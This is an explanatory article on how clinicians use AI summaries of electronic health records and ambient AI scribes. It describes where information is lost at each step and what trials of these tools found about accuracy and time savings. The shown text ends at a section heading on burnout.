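# Clinician reliance on AI summaries of patient records and what gets lost

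## Patient records and the AI tools that condense them

An AI summary of a patient record is a short text written by a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. It condenses what clinicians have entered about a patient, or what a patient and a clinician said in a consultation. Hospitals and clinics in the United States took up these tools in the mid-2020s, often within the record software their staff already used. Doctors may now read a paragraph or two before meeting a patient instead of reading through old notes, or correct and sign a draft note instead of typing one. Either way, someone makes decisions about a patient from a text much shorter than its source, and will not see what was left out or changed without checking that source.

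### What a chart contains, and for whom

The chart is everything held in a patient's electronic health record: notes, letters, test results, orders and medication lists. Many people write in it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) counted notes by physicians, nurses, therapists, social workers and front-desk staff at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The software is modeled on the old paper folder, so every encounter produces a new document and every author writes a separate one. The chart is therefore organized by date and author rather than by illness, and ten years of information about one patient's diabetes may be scattered across hundreds of notes.

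A single note also has several purposes. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* (Chen, Leung and Bajra) lists four: to remind the author of their own reasoning, to inform colleagues, to serve as a legal and billing record, and to explain the illness to the patient, now that many patients can open their notes. A note's readers also have different needs, so no summary could suit them all equally well. In a sample of 250 notes from two Seattle teaching hospitals, *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) found an average of 16.1 views per note, by a wide range of professions. Junior doctors wrote partly for their "future selves". Nurses and therapists told the researchers they wanted more detail on discharge plans and would happily lose the laboratory results, while hospital service leaders wanted the medication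 list kept.

### Why charts have become hard to read

The clearest measurement of how patient records have grown comes from emergency departments, where doctors usually meet patients for the first time. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available at each of 730,968 emergency visits to a Wisconsin health system. The median patient had 5 earlier notes, or 1,735 words, in 2006 and 359 notes, or 58,662 words, in 2022. The comparison overstates the growth somewhat, because the hospital switched on its electronic system in 2006 with nearly empty charts. The 2022 figure is the one that matters to a doctor on shift, and it is an undercount because it leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and anything from other health systems.

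At 250 words a minute, 58,662 words take almost four hours to read. Emergency physicians often see three or more new patients an hour, which leaves about 20 minutes for each, including the examination. Patterson and colleagues also found that 19% of visits in 2022 and January 2023 involved a chart longer than *Moby Dick*. *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* (Gross, 2026) exaggerates this finding by quoting a Wisconsin physician as saying that every chart is now that long. Charts are much shorter across a whole patient population. The median record at Penn Medicine had 4,285 words, in a count that covered six years of notes and included patients who had rarely been seen.

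Individual notes have grown too. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 2.7 million notes from an Oregon medical center and found that the median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. By 2018, clinicians typed 29% of the average note and copied 15%. The other 56% came from templates, which can insert normal examination findings that nobody observed.

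Much of the text in patient charts is duplicated. Steinkamp and colleagues searched 104 million notes from 2015 to 2020 for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, and classed 50.1% of all words as duplicates. A little over half of the duplicate text came from the same author's earlier notes, and the rest came from other clinicians' notes. The share of duplicated words rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020, though part of that rise may come from the method, because notes from early 2015 had little earlier text in the collection to match.

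Clinicians copy important facts that stay true, such as an old operation, into today's note because those facts become hard to find as new notes pile up. Steinkamp and colleagues regard this copying as a rational response to badly designed software and warn against simply banning it. Telephone notes contain little copied text, but they average only 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about a dozen of them to collect 500 words of new information.

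Copying text from earlier notes carries errors and outdated statements forward. In Seattle, the median hospital note shared 66% of its text with the previous day's note on the same patient. Physicians reviewed 88 such pairs of notes and judged that the copied text posed some clinical risk in 23 of them, though the risk was mostly minimal. One note still listed surgery for "today" a day after the operation. Another listed an MRI scan as planned when its results were already in the same note.

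Estimates of how long clinicians spend reading records depend on what researchers count. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites Overhage and McCallie's 2020 analysis of about 100 million encounters, which put chart review at over five minutes per patient. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* (Rotenstein and Molina, 2024) cites a median of 6.82 minutes per encounter for emergency physicians, but that covers all work in the record, not only reading. A doctor at UNC Health (2026), a North Carolina health system, described spending nearly three hours reading records the night before a clinic. In five minutes a clinician can read about 1,250 words, or about 2% of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin, so the realistic alternative to an AI summary is usually a skim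 of the chart and seldom a full reading.

The chart itself does not contain everything its authors knew. Chen and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that notes often fail to show how a clinician connects a patient's problems or what the clinician thinks about them. Clinicians also leave things out of the hospital summaries they write by hand.

### Three kinds of tool

Epic Systems, the dominant American vendor of hospital record software, sells AI tools for three different jobs, all described in its *AI for Clinicians*. The tools differ in what the model condenses and in who reviews the draft before it affects the patient, though people tend to group them together as "AI documentation".

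| Tool | What the model condenses | Who reads the result | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | Existing entries in the chart | A clinician preparing to see the patient | Usually nobody |
| Hospital summary | The entries from one hospital stay | The family doctor or next care team, often the patient too | The clinician who discharges the patient |
| Ambient scribe | A recorded consultation, which the software also transcribes | The clinician who held the consultation, then anyone who opens the chart | The clinician who held the consultation |

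The signature matters because the named person who signs is supposed to have checked the text first. A chart summary normally has no such step, and the doctor reads it on a screen and acts. Kahl and colleagues consider the doctor responsible for verifying the summary and liable for acting on a mistake in it.

Clinicians who check AI summaries also differ in how well they know the patient. A clinician who corrects an ambient scribe's draft was in the room, usually not long before, and can compare the draft with memory. A clinician who signs a hospital summary has normally treated the patient, though perhaps only for the last day or two of the stay. A clinician who reads a chart summary has the least to check it against, and may want the summary because they have never met the patient.

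The tools are also beginning to merge. On August 3, 2026, four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first to use an Epic visit tool that brings up chart information during the conversation while drafting the note. Once the clinician signs the note, it becomes part of the chart, and the next chart summary may draw on it.

### How a summary can mislead

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 who comes to a new doctor about a painful knee. Her chart shows that she takes apixaban, a blood thinner, at 5 mg twice a day. Two years ago she had a bleeding stomach ulcer while taking ibuprofen. Last month a cardiologist wrote that her chest pain was almost certainly muscular, and booked a stress test only as a precaution. A summary of this chart (the source) could go wrong in any of these ways:

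- An omission is clinically relevant information that is in the source and missing from the summary. "She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day and has come about knee pain." Every word is correct, but the ulcer has gone, and the doctor may prescribe an anti-inflammatory that makes her bleed again.
- A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports. "She had a knee replacement in 2019." Most studies call this a hallucination.
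- An alteration contradicts the source. "She takes apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day."
- An emphasis shift changes the prominence, certainty or framing of facts so that the reader draws a different conclusion. "Cardiology has booked a stress test for her chest pain." This is true, and most doctors would take from it that the cardiologist suspects heart disease.

Fabrications and alterations make up the commission errors, as opposed to omissions. The line between an omission and an emphasis shift is less clear, since the sentence about the stress test misleads by leaving out the cardiologist's opinion. What counts as an omission also depends on the reader, since the ulcer is vital to someone choosing a painkiller but nearly irrelevant to someone fitting a hearing aid.

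All of these definitions compare the summary with its source, not with the patient. If the chart still contains yesterday's plan for an MRI, a summary that repeats the plan is faithful but out of date, and an evaluation that checks only for departures from the source will pass it.

Automation bias is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and so to miss its errors. A doctor who reads "2.5 mg" in a summary could open the medication list with one click, but may not because the last fifty summaries were fine and patients are waiting. A clinician can read this way for months without harm, as long as the summaries happen to be right.

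Real summaries contain the same errors. Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians at UC San Diego try Epic's chart summary on recent patient records before the health system deployed it. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when a cardiology note called it severe. Another left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it condensed mentioned it.

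Kahl and colleagues write that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations. Their study collected comments and did not measure detection, so this is a judgment, but the reasoning for it is fairly strong. A reader can doubt a false statement and look it up or ask the patient, but an omission gives the reader nothing to doubt. Worse, readers tend to take an omission for a negative finding, because a summary that leaves out an ulcer looks the same as the summary of a patient who never had one. The physician who noticed that the summary left out the transplant assessment could trace it to one of the underlying notes, but reading those notes is the work that a summary is meant to save.

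Missing facts are usually harder to notice than altered ones, but there are exceptions. A doctor who always looks for allergies will notice when a summary has no line about them, and a plausible alteration can easily slip by (2.5 mg is a real dose of apixaban). Epic's summaries cite the notes they draw on, and so does Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero*, an assistant that the health system built for its own staff. These citations let a reader check a sentence against its source note, but they don't help the reader find facts that the summary left out.

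### How widely clinicians use chart summaries

Epic has published the largest figures. In early February 2026 it reported that Insights, its chart-summary feature, was being used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. In August its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers that more than 300 healthcare organizations were using the summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The same article puts Epic's share of the market for acute-care record systems at 43.7%. Epic's *Real Results Right Now*, from March, reports that over 85% of customers use Epic's AI, but that figure covers every AI feature the company sells, including billing tools.

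These counts come from the vendor and measure uses rather than patients. They do not show how often clinicians then opened the notes behind a summary. Epic also reports that 68% of surveyed users said summaries that included notes from other organizations had shown them something about a patient that they would not otherwise have found. This is the users' impression rather than a measurement, but it is believable given how little of a long chart anyone reads unaided.

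Other tools are used on a smaller scale. UNC Health has adopted a chart summary tool called Evidently and reports that doctors at its pilot hospital saved 15 minutes per admission. One doctor who used to work three hours in the evening now spends half as long. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero had just over 50 users in January 2026 and had produced more than 1,000 outputs in its first three months.

Research has mostly tested simpler tasks than the ones these products perform. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, found 30 peer-reviewed studies published up to June 2024. All 30 tested models on existing data, and none followed clinicians at work. In 17 of them the model summarized radiology reports, and only one study analyzed risks to patient safety. Summarizing a single scan report is much easier than summarizing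 359 notes by dozens of authors, where half the text is copied and some is out of date.

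## How a chart summary is made and where information drops out

A model that summarizes a chart of 359 notes may never receive most of them. The software around the model first selects which types of notes to use and how far back to go. It may then search those notes for the relevant ones, and it has to fit the result within the model's input limit. It also adds a prompt, the written instructions for what the summary should contain. The model writes the summary, and the record software lays it out on a screen. Information can be lost at every step, and the clinician usually sees only the finished text.

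Physicians reported several of these losses in UC San Diego's test of Epic's tool. In August and September 2024, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians rated 208 summaries, 133 of them positively, and commented on 147. Kahl and colleagues sorted the comments by theme and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 mentions of missing information, 27 of limits on how much text the tool could take in, 20 of confusing content, and 5 of hallucinations or other false statements.

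Those figures include only what ten people noticed and chose to write down, so they are not error rates. They probably understate omissions most, since those are usually the hardest errors to notice. Some physicians also rated a summary positively and then criticized it in the comment box, so counting only thumbs-up ratings would probably have missed some of the problems.

### Which notes, and how far back

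The version at UC San Diego used only hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and clinic physicians' notes. Information from nursing notes, telephone notes, laboratory results and radiology reports could reach the summary only if a physician had written it into one of those notes.

The physician CT Lin took notes on a talk about the Hartford health system's pilot of Epic's chart summaries (*Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*, 2026). One outpatient summary reported that a patient had lost weight, but the tool worked mainly from notes and did not have access to the radiology study that showed a mass in the patient's lung. Nothing in the summary was false, but the clinician reasonably considered it misleading, because unexplained weight loss and weight loss with a lung mass call for very different next steps. Outpatient clinicians soon stopped using the summaries,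 and Hartford set them aside to revisit later. Inpatient teams were delighted with their tool, which drafted an account of the hospital stay.

Time limits also leave information out. Epic's outpatient summary covers the past three years, according to *From Notes to Knowledge*, Akron Children's training slides for clinicians. A drug reaction from four years ago would be missing unless someone had repeated it in a newer note. A clinician who remembers the three-year limit can look further back, but the summary doesn't show whether there is anything older to find.

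Vendors and hospitals have been widening the range of records their AI tools use. Epic now says its outpatient summaries draw on recent notes and external data. It also plans a conversational search across notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero already searches images and scanned documents.

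Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, a chat window inside the record software, lets clinicians choose data sources and dates on the opening screen before they request a summary or ask a question. Stanford opened it to its physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) counted 1,075 trained users and more than 23,000 sessions in about the first three months in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. Over half of the sessions included records from other organizations, and a third used every available type of data.

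Selecting a wide range of records can help. One user was consulting on a lymph node biopsy that almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to classify. ChatEHR brought up a diagnosis from an outside institution, which pointed the pathologists toward the right answer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that choosing records takes skill. A user who selects one year of notes to save time leaves out the same records that a vendor's default would, but at least knows they were left out. ChatEHR's standing instructions also tell the model that, when it cannot answer a question, it should mention that the information may lie outside the selected dates. This helps someone who asks about a stomach ulcer, but not someone who has never heard of the ulcer and asks for a general summary.

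### Searching for the relevant notes

Some tools add a retrieval step, in which software searches the permitted material and passes on only what seems relevant. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, tested a version of this at UC San Francisco, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write one-sentence summaries for 99 emergency visits. The model first received the patient's complaint and the types of note available, then selected which types to retrieve, choosing 53% of them on average.

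The model's requests were mostly sensible. It always requested the electrocardiogram report for patients who were short of breath, and never for patients with back pain. But it is hard to tell from a note's title what a colleague happened to write in it. The model requested progress notes in only 19% of cases, so it would usually have missed a drug reaction recorded only in a progress note.

A cruder filter had already removed much more. The researchers drew the model's input only from the latest note of each type from the patient's latest hospital stay, seven notes at most. The emergency physicians who judged the summaries saw the same notes, so they could notice when the model had skipped something in them, but not when the notes themselves lacked something important. The model's summaries scored higher for completeness than the ones physicians had written, but the scores measured completeness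 only against those notes.

Retrieval can also fail. If a query for allergies times out, the summary will look just like that of a patient without allergies. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a proposed design for such tools, would label each part of the chart to show whether the software had found data, met an error or had not searched. This would be an easy way to warn the reader.

### Fitting the text into the context window

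A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tool at UC San Diego ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for the input and summary combined. One physician complained, "Token limit restricted summary to only 2 notes".

Suppose the invented woman with the painful knee has a chart as long as the Wisconsin median, 58,662 words in 359 notes. At four tokens for every three words, a common rule of thumb for English, her chart comes to about 78,000 tokens. Clinical text often needs more because it is full of abbreviations and numbers. If the prompt and the finished summary take up 1,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 leaves 7,192 for notes, which is about 5,400 words, or 9% of the chart.

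Suppose the tool takes the permitted notes in order from newest to oldest, and that a clinic note is 900 words long and a discharge summary 2,310. These lengths are close to the averages for progress notes and discharge summaries in San Francisco.

| Note, newest first | Tokens | Running total | 8,192-token window | 128,000-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology clinic, 1 month ago | 1,200 | 1,200 | Included | Included |
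| Family doctor, 5 months ago | 1,200 | 2,400 | Included | Included |
| Discharge summary for pneumonia, 10 months ago | 3,080 | 5,480 | Included | Included |
| Family doctor, 14 months ago | 1,200 | 6,680 | Included | Included |
| Family doctor, 20 months ago | 1,200 | 7,880 | Left out | Included |
| Discharge summary for bleeding ulcer, 24 months ago | 3,080 | 10,960 | Left out | Included |

With the smaller window, the model never receives the discharge summary about the ulcer. The AI summary can still mention the ulcer if someone copied that information into one of the four newer notes, so the copying that makes charts longer also protects old facts from this kind of loss. The larger window would hold all 359 notes if the tool's settings allowed that many.

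Whether the reader can tell that notes were cut depends on the tool. The physicians in San Diego picked notes from a list and evidently saw when the limit cut their selection short, because they complained about it 27 times. A tool that picks the notes itself could trim them without the reader knowing. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found the same weakness outside summarization. Models with a limit of 8,192 tokens answered questions about longer records much less accurately, although those records also came from different patients, whose cases may have been more complicated.

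Context windows have grown a great deal since. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's tool for drafting hospital summaries in Groningen, the Netherlands, in April 2025. The tool ran on GPT-4o with a window of 128,000 tokens and cut nothing from the notes. Kahl and colleagues cite a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.1.

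Some records are too long even for these windows. Only about 35% of ChatEHR queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens, and Stanford's largest records reach 20 million. These counts include laboratory results, orders and outside records, mostly in a data format much wordier than plain notes. ChatEHR splits a record that is too long into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel and assembles the answers. This avoids truncation, but it can separate facts that need to be read together. The ulcer may be in one chunk and a new prescription for ibuprofen in another. If either is left out of the partial answers, nobody will see the danger, and a clinician reading the assembled text has no particular reason to suspect a gap.

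### What larger windows leave unsolved

A model that receives the whole chart still has to find the few facts that matter. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder this search makes it to answer clinical questions. It used 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, based on the real records of 976 patients. Seventeen models answered each question from the key evidence alone, from the records of the day of the decision, and from the full history up to that day, which averaged 30,800 tokens.

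Every model scored lower with the full history than with the key evidence, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Its context window could hold about thirty such histories, so truncation cannot explain the drop. Accuracy also fell as the histories grew longer. But 14 of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day records, so removing old notes would not solve the problem. The test covered small or fast models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less accuracy.

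How a tool fills its window can matter as much as the window's size. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 7,000 tokens of patient history each, close to what the San Diego tool could hold. The models correctly answered 44% of the answerable questions on average when given the newest hospital stays, and 62% when given the passages that best matched the question. The newest-first method failed mainly on old facts. One model's accuracy fell from 84% to 36% as the evidence moved from the latest few stays to more than twenty stays back. The patient histories were synthetic dialogues based on real hospital records, and are probably tidier than a real chart.

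Akinrele and colleagues also conclude that a longer history does not necessarily help, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of their models had context windows too small for many of the histories, and one of these mostly failed to produce a valid answer. The two models that could fit the full histories scored only about two points lower with them than with the best retrieval method.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found retrieval better than supplying the full history. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), supplying the full history did slightly better, with 64.5% of answers correct against 61.2% for retrieval. Retrieval is also harder to target for a general summary than for the questions in these tests, because "summarize this patient" doesn't name anything to search for, as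 a question about a blood thinner does.

*ClinTraceBench* also tested four models on a subset of 20 patients. They answered 40% to 51% of questions correctly from five retrieved extracts, but only 31% to 42% from a 1,000-token summary of the history. Doubling the summary from 500 to 1,000 tokens made three of the four models less accurate. Evidently, a summary written before anyone knows the question leaves out many of the answers, and making it longer does not reliably restore them.

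### The prompt

Epic's tool at UC San Diego used one fixed prompt for every specialty, and Kahl and colleagues think this probably caused some of the omissions. The summaries also included irrelevant details, such as bunions and chicken pox in a list given to a physician preparing for a colonoscopy.

Clinicians cannot easily check what the prompt tells the model to leave out. The prompt used in Groningen told the model to put clinically relevant events first and omit routine detail, but Mehri and colleagues could not publish its exact wording because it belongs to Epic. They also could not adapt it to specialties, because all 16 departments used the same prompt. ChatEHR leaves more to the user, who can ask for a cardiology history or a list of past operations. A specific request makes the summary more likely to include what the clinician wants, but no more likely to include facts the clinician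 would not think to ask about.

### Writing the summary

Even when the right notes reach the model, it may leave out important facts. In their comments, Kahl and colleagues often found that information was missing from the summary even though it was in a note the tool had summarized. One summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, although her doctor had changed her medication because of it. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms, but a single case isn't enough to tell.

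In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital summaries for 25 stays at an academic medical center. Software flagged sentences from the notes that the summaries might have missed, and two physicians reviewed them. The summaries averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions confirmed by at least one physician. That count would be lower if both physicians had to agree, but the true number may be higher because they saw at most ten flagged sentences per summary. The notes for a stay averaged only about 600 sentences, far less than the model can take in, so truncation is an unlikely cause.

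The Groningen results fit with this. The tool received every permitted note in full, but reviewers still gave its summaries a median of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 5 for the physicians' summaries. Part of that gap may come from earlier steps, since the tool received laboratory and imaging results only if someone had written them into a note.

The model can also change facts as it writes. In one case, it changed a severe aortic stenosis to a moderate one. Kahl and colleagues report the error this way in a table, but their discussion describes a change from moderate to severe. The table is the more reliable source because it quotes the physician who found the error. The direction matters to the patient because understating a stenosis may delay a valve replacement, while overstating it would more likely lead to an extra scan.

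In a 10% sample of ChatEHR conversations from routine use at Stanford between September and December 2025, Shah and colleagues found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary (0.73 fabrications and 1.60 alterations). The sample contained 719 summaries, half of which had one unsupported claim or none. A manual review of an earlier sample from the pilot found that the typical errors were events in the wrong order, mixed-up laboratory values or vital signs, actions credited to the wrong person, and misunderstandings of the overall plan, such as a lung workup described as a heart workup. Golchini and colleagues also found errors in timing. With their first prompts, GPT-4o presented events from earlier stays as part of the current visit, and they had to add worked examples to the prompt.

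The Stanford averages are estimates by an LLM judge, a second language model that compared each passage of a summary with similar passages from the record. It was instructed to count changing a "probable" diagnosis to a "definite" one as an inaccuracy, so the 1.60 alterations may include some shifts in emphasis.

Checking each claim in a summary against the record cannot detect omissions, because a missing fact is not a claim that can be checked. A summary that said only "71-year-old woman" would get a perfect error score of zero if her age and sex were correct. Longer summaries make more claims that could be wrong, so a hospital that tried only to lower this score might end up with shorter summaries that leave out more.

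### What appears on the screen

The last cut happens in the display. Oracle's *Summaries*, a help page for its record software, describes a summary for an upcoming visit that shows five items in each section and puts the rest behind a "See More" link. The reader can tell that something is missing and get it back with a click, which no earlier step allows. Oracle also links each summary to a list of its sources, so a doctor who knows that the patient had a scan last week could notice if the scan is not on the list.

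A summary that includes everything can be very long. For one patient with 21 medical problems, Hartford's tool wrote a problem-by-problem summary, and the six paragraphs Lin saw on the slide were only part of it. A busy doctor will skim a text that long and can miss the ulcer even when the summary includes it.

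## Ambient scribes in clinics and what trials of them measured

An ambient scribe works from a conversation instead of a chart, so information can go missing before there is any text to summarize. It first uses speech recognition to turn a recording of the conversation into a transcript.

### From the recording to the signed note

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, gives a rate of about 6% for professional transcribers. It also cites a comparison of ten systems on spoken orthodontic records, in which the best commercial product scored 5.4%. At that rate, the transcript of a 2,000-word consultation would contain 108 errors, most of them harmless. But the measure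 counts a missing "the" the same as a misheard drug name. One of the ten systems changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes.

Those recordings were also easier than a real consultation. O'Kane and colleagues report that accuracy falls when a room is noisy or several people talk. Error rates are higher for non-native English speakers, and higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the size of the difference varies between systems.

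The software also has to work out who said what. Suppose the invented woman with the painful knee brings her daughter, who mentions taking ibuprofen for her own back. If the software attributes that remark to the patient, the note will wrongly record that she is taking ibuprofen, which once made her stomach bleed, along with her blood thinner. Speech recognition also often drops or misreads short sounds such as "uh-uh", which may be the patient's whole answer when the doctor asks whether she has noticed black stools, a sign of bleeding.

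Next, the language model sorts the transcript under the headings of a template, such as history, examination and plan. This step makes a scribe more useful than dictation software. In an example from Medical Economics (2026), a patient mentions chest pain, digresses about a grandchild's soccer game, and five minutes later mentions being short of breath. A good draft puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the soccer game.

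The model can also change the meaning of a correct transcript when it selects what goes in the note. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation from Fox and colleagues' test of three commercial scribes. The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, but one scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

An AI scribe can make a worse error by dropping a negation. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a case collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. A patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Either the speech recognition or the language model could have lost the word, and the finished note doesn't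 show which.

A template can also turn what a patient reported into something a doctor observed. If the woman says her knee was swollen last week, the draft may put "swollen knee" under the examination heading, and a surgeon who reads it later will assume that someone examined the knee and saw the swelling. Scribes can also miss what a doctor did observe. If the doctor feels fluid in the joint but doesn't say so, the scribe can't record it. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically underrepresent examination findings that the clinician doesn't say aloud, nonverbal cues, and concerns that a patient raises in passing.

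Scribe products differ considerably in what they keep. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent between scribes that processed the same encounter.

Some scribes also give the model information from the chart. The note can then include a dose that nobody said aloud, but it can also repeat an outdated entry. If the woman's old medication list still includes ibuprofen, today's note may list it as a current medication.

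Finally, the clinician edits and signs the draft note. In one product comparison, the draft for a 15-minute consultation was ready in about a minute, and with most of the scribes the clinician had to copy and paste it into the chart. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires users to check each note before adding it to the record, and makes them responsible for its accuracy.

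### How many clinicians use them

The most detailed US figures come from individual health systems. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 (21%) received access to a scribe. The share ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham in Boston to 64% at Yale New Haven, but the centers had different rules about who could have one, and Yale contributed only 121 clinicians. Large groups that adopt the tools can use them heavily. BJGP Life's *The double edged sword* cites a paper by Tierney and colleagues on more than 2.5 million uses in about a year.

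*Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners (GPs), in which 14% used a scribe, 39% intended to start soon and 46% had no plans to. NHS England has encouraged the use of scribes. In January 2026 it published a registry of 19 suppliers, which self-certify that they meet its standards, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. By the end of August, Stanciuc counted 27 products in use in England.

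*Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch that more than 40% of Australian doctors use scribes. In Canada, Ontario's government recommends particular scribes to its doctors, and the province's auditor general has found errors in them, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The recommendation is evidence of official support, but it gives little indication of how many doctors use the products.

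### How much time they save

Health systems bought scribes mainly to cut the time clinicians spend typing, and the best trials measured that time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual way of writing notes. The physicians came from 14 specialties, and the trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table shows how each scribe group changed relative to the usual-care group. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

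| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Burnout and work environment, scale 10–50, higher is better | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load, scale 0–400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, scale 0–4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The time savings look small when measured in seconds. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The usual-care group, which had no scribe, also sped up by 18 seconds. The difference between the groups was therefore about 23 seconds, but without a control group, all 41 would have looked like Nabla's effect.

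The average also includes visits where physicians didn't use the scribes, and they used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits where physicians used it, it would have saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits. This estimate is rough because physicians chose when to use the scribe and may have picked the visits that suited it.

Consultant360 describes another randomized trial, in which 66 practitioners in two states received a scribe on one of three schedules over 24 weeks. They too used it for less than half of their notes (38% of 71,487). Rotenstein and colleagues mention a randomized trial, apparently this one, which found that practitioners spent less total time in the record with a scribe, but found no clear change in work outside hours once the researchers excluded outliers.

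The five-center study by Rotenstein and colleagues is much larger but not randomized. They compared changes among clinicians who received a scribe with changes over the same months among colleagues without one, a method called difference-in-differences. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, access to a scribe was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation, a 10% reduction. Total time in the record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, a change that could be due to chance. Total time fell slightly less than documentation time, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the time saved on other work in the record, including checking notes for accuracy.

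Clinicians with a scribe also saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected. In the raw averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, but by less among clinicians with a scribe (from 28.2 to 26.8, compared with 26.3 to 24.5 among those without). Raw documentation time fell by about seven minutes in the scribe group and rose by about seven in the other, so around half of the gap comes from clinicians without scribes taking longer. These averages are cruder than the adjusted results, and the "after" period includes some months before individual clinicians had their scribe.

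Primary care clinicians saved more documentation time than surgical specialists (26.9 minutes versus 7.0). Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes and saw about one more patient a week. Rotenstein and colleagues write that only about 32% of adopters used it that often, but that figure treats 452 clinicians with unknown usage as light users. Among those with known usage, the share was 43%. Clinicians opted in at four of the five centers, so the frequent users may be people whose work suited a scribe from the start.

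Scribes saved far less time in both studies than in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care clinicians in mock consultations spent 69.1% less time on documentation with a scribe. NHS England's claim that scribes save up to two or three minutes per patient is also well above the UCLA result, although British consultations and records are different enough that both figures could be right.

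Clinicians' impressions are a poor substitute for logs. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the vast majority of 310 physicians thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Physicians who had spent the most time on documentation before had the largest logged reductions, but part of this pattern would be expected even without the scribe, since unusually high values tend to fall on a second measurement.

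### Burnout and attention to the patient

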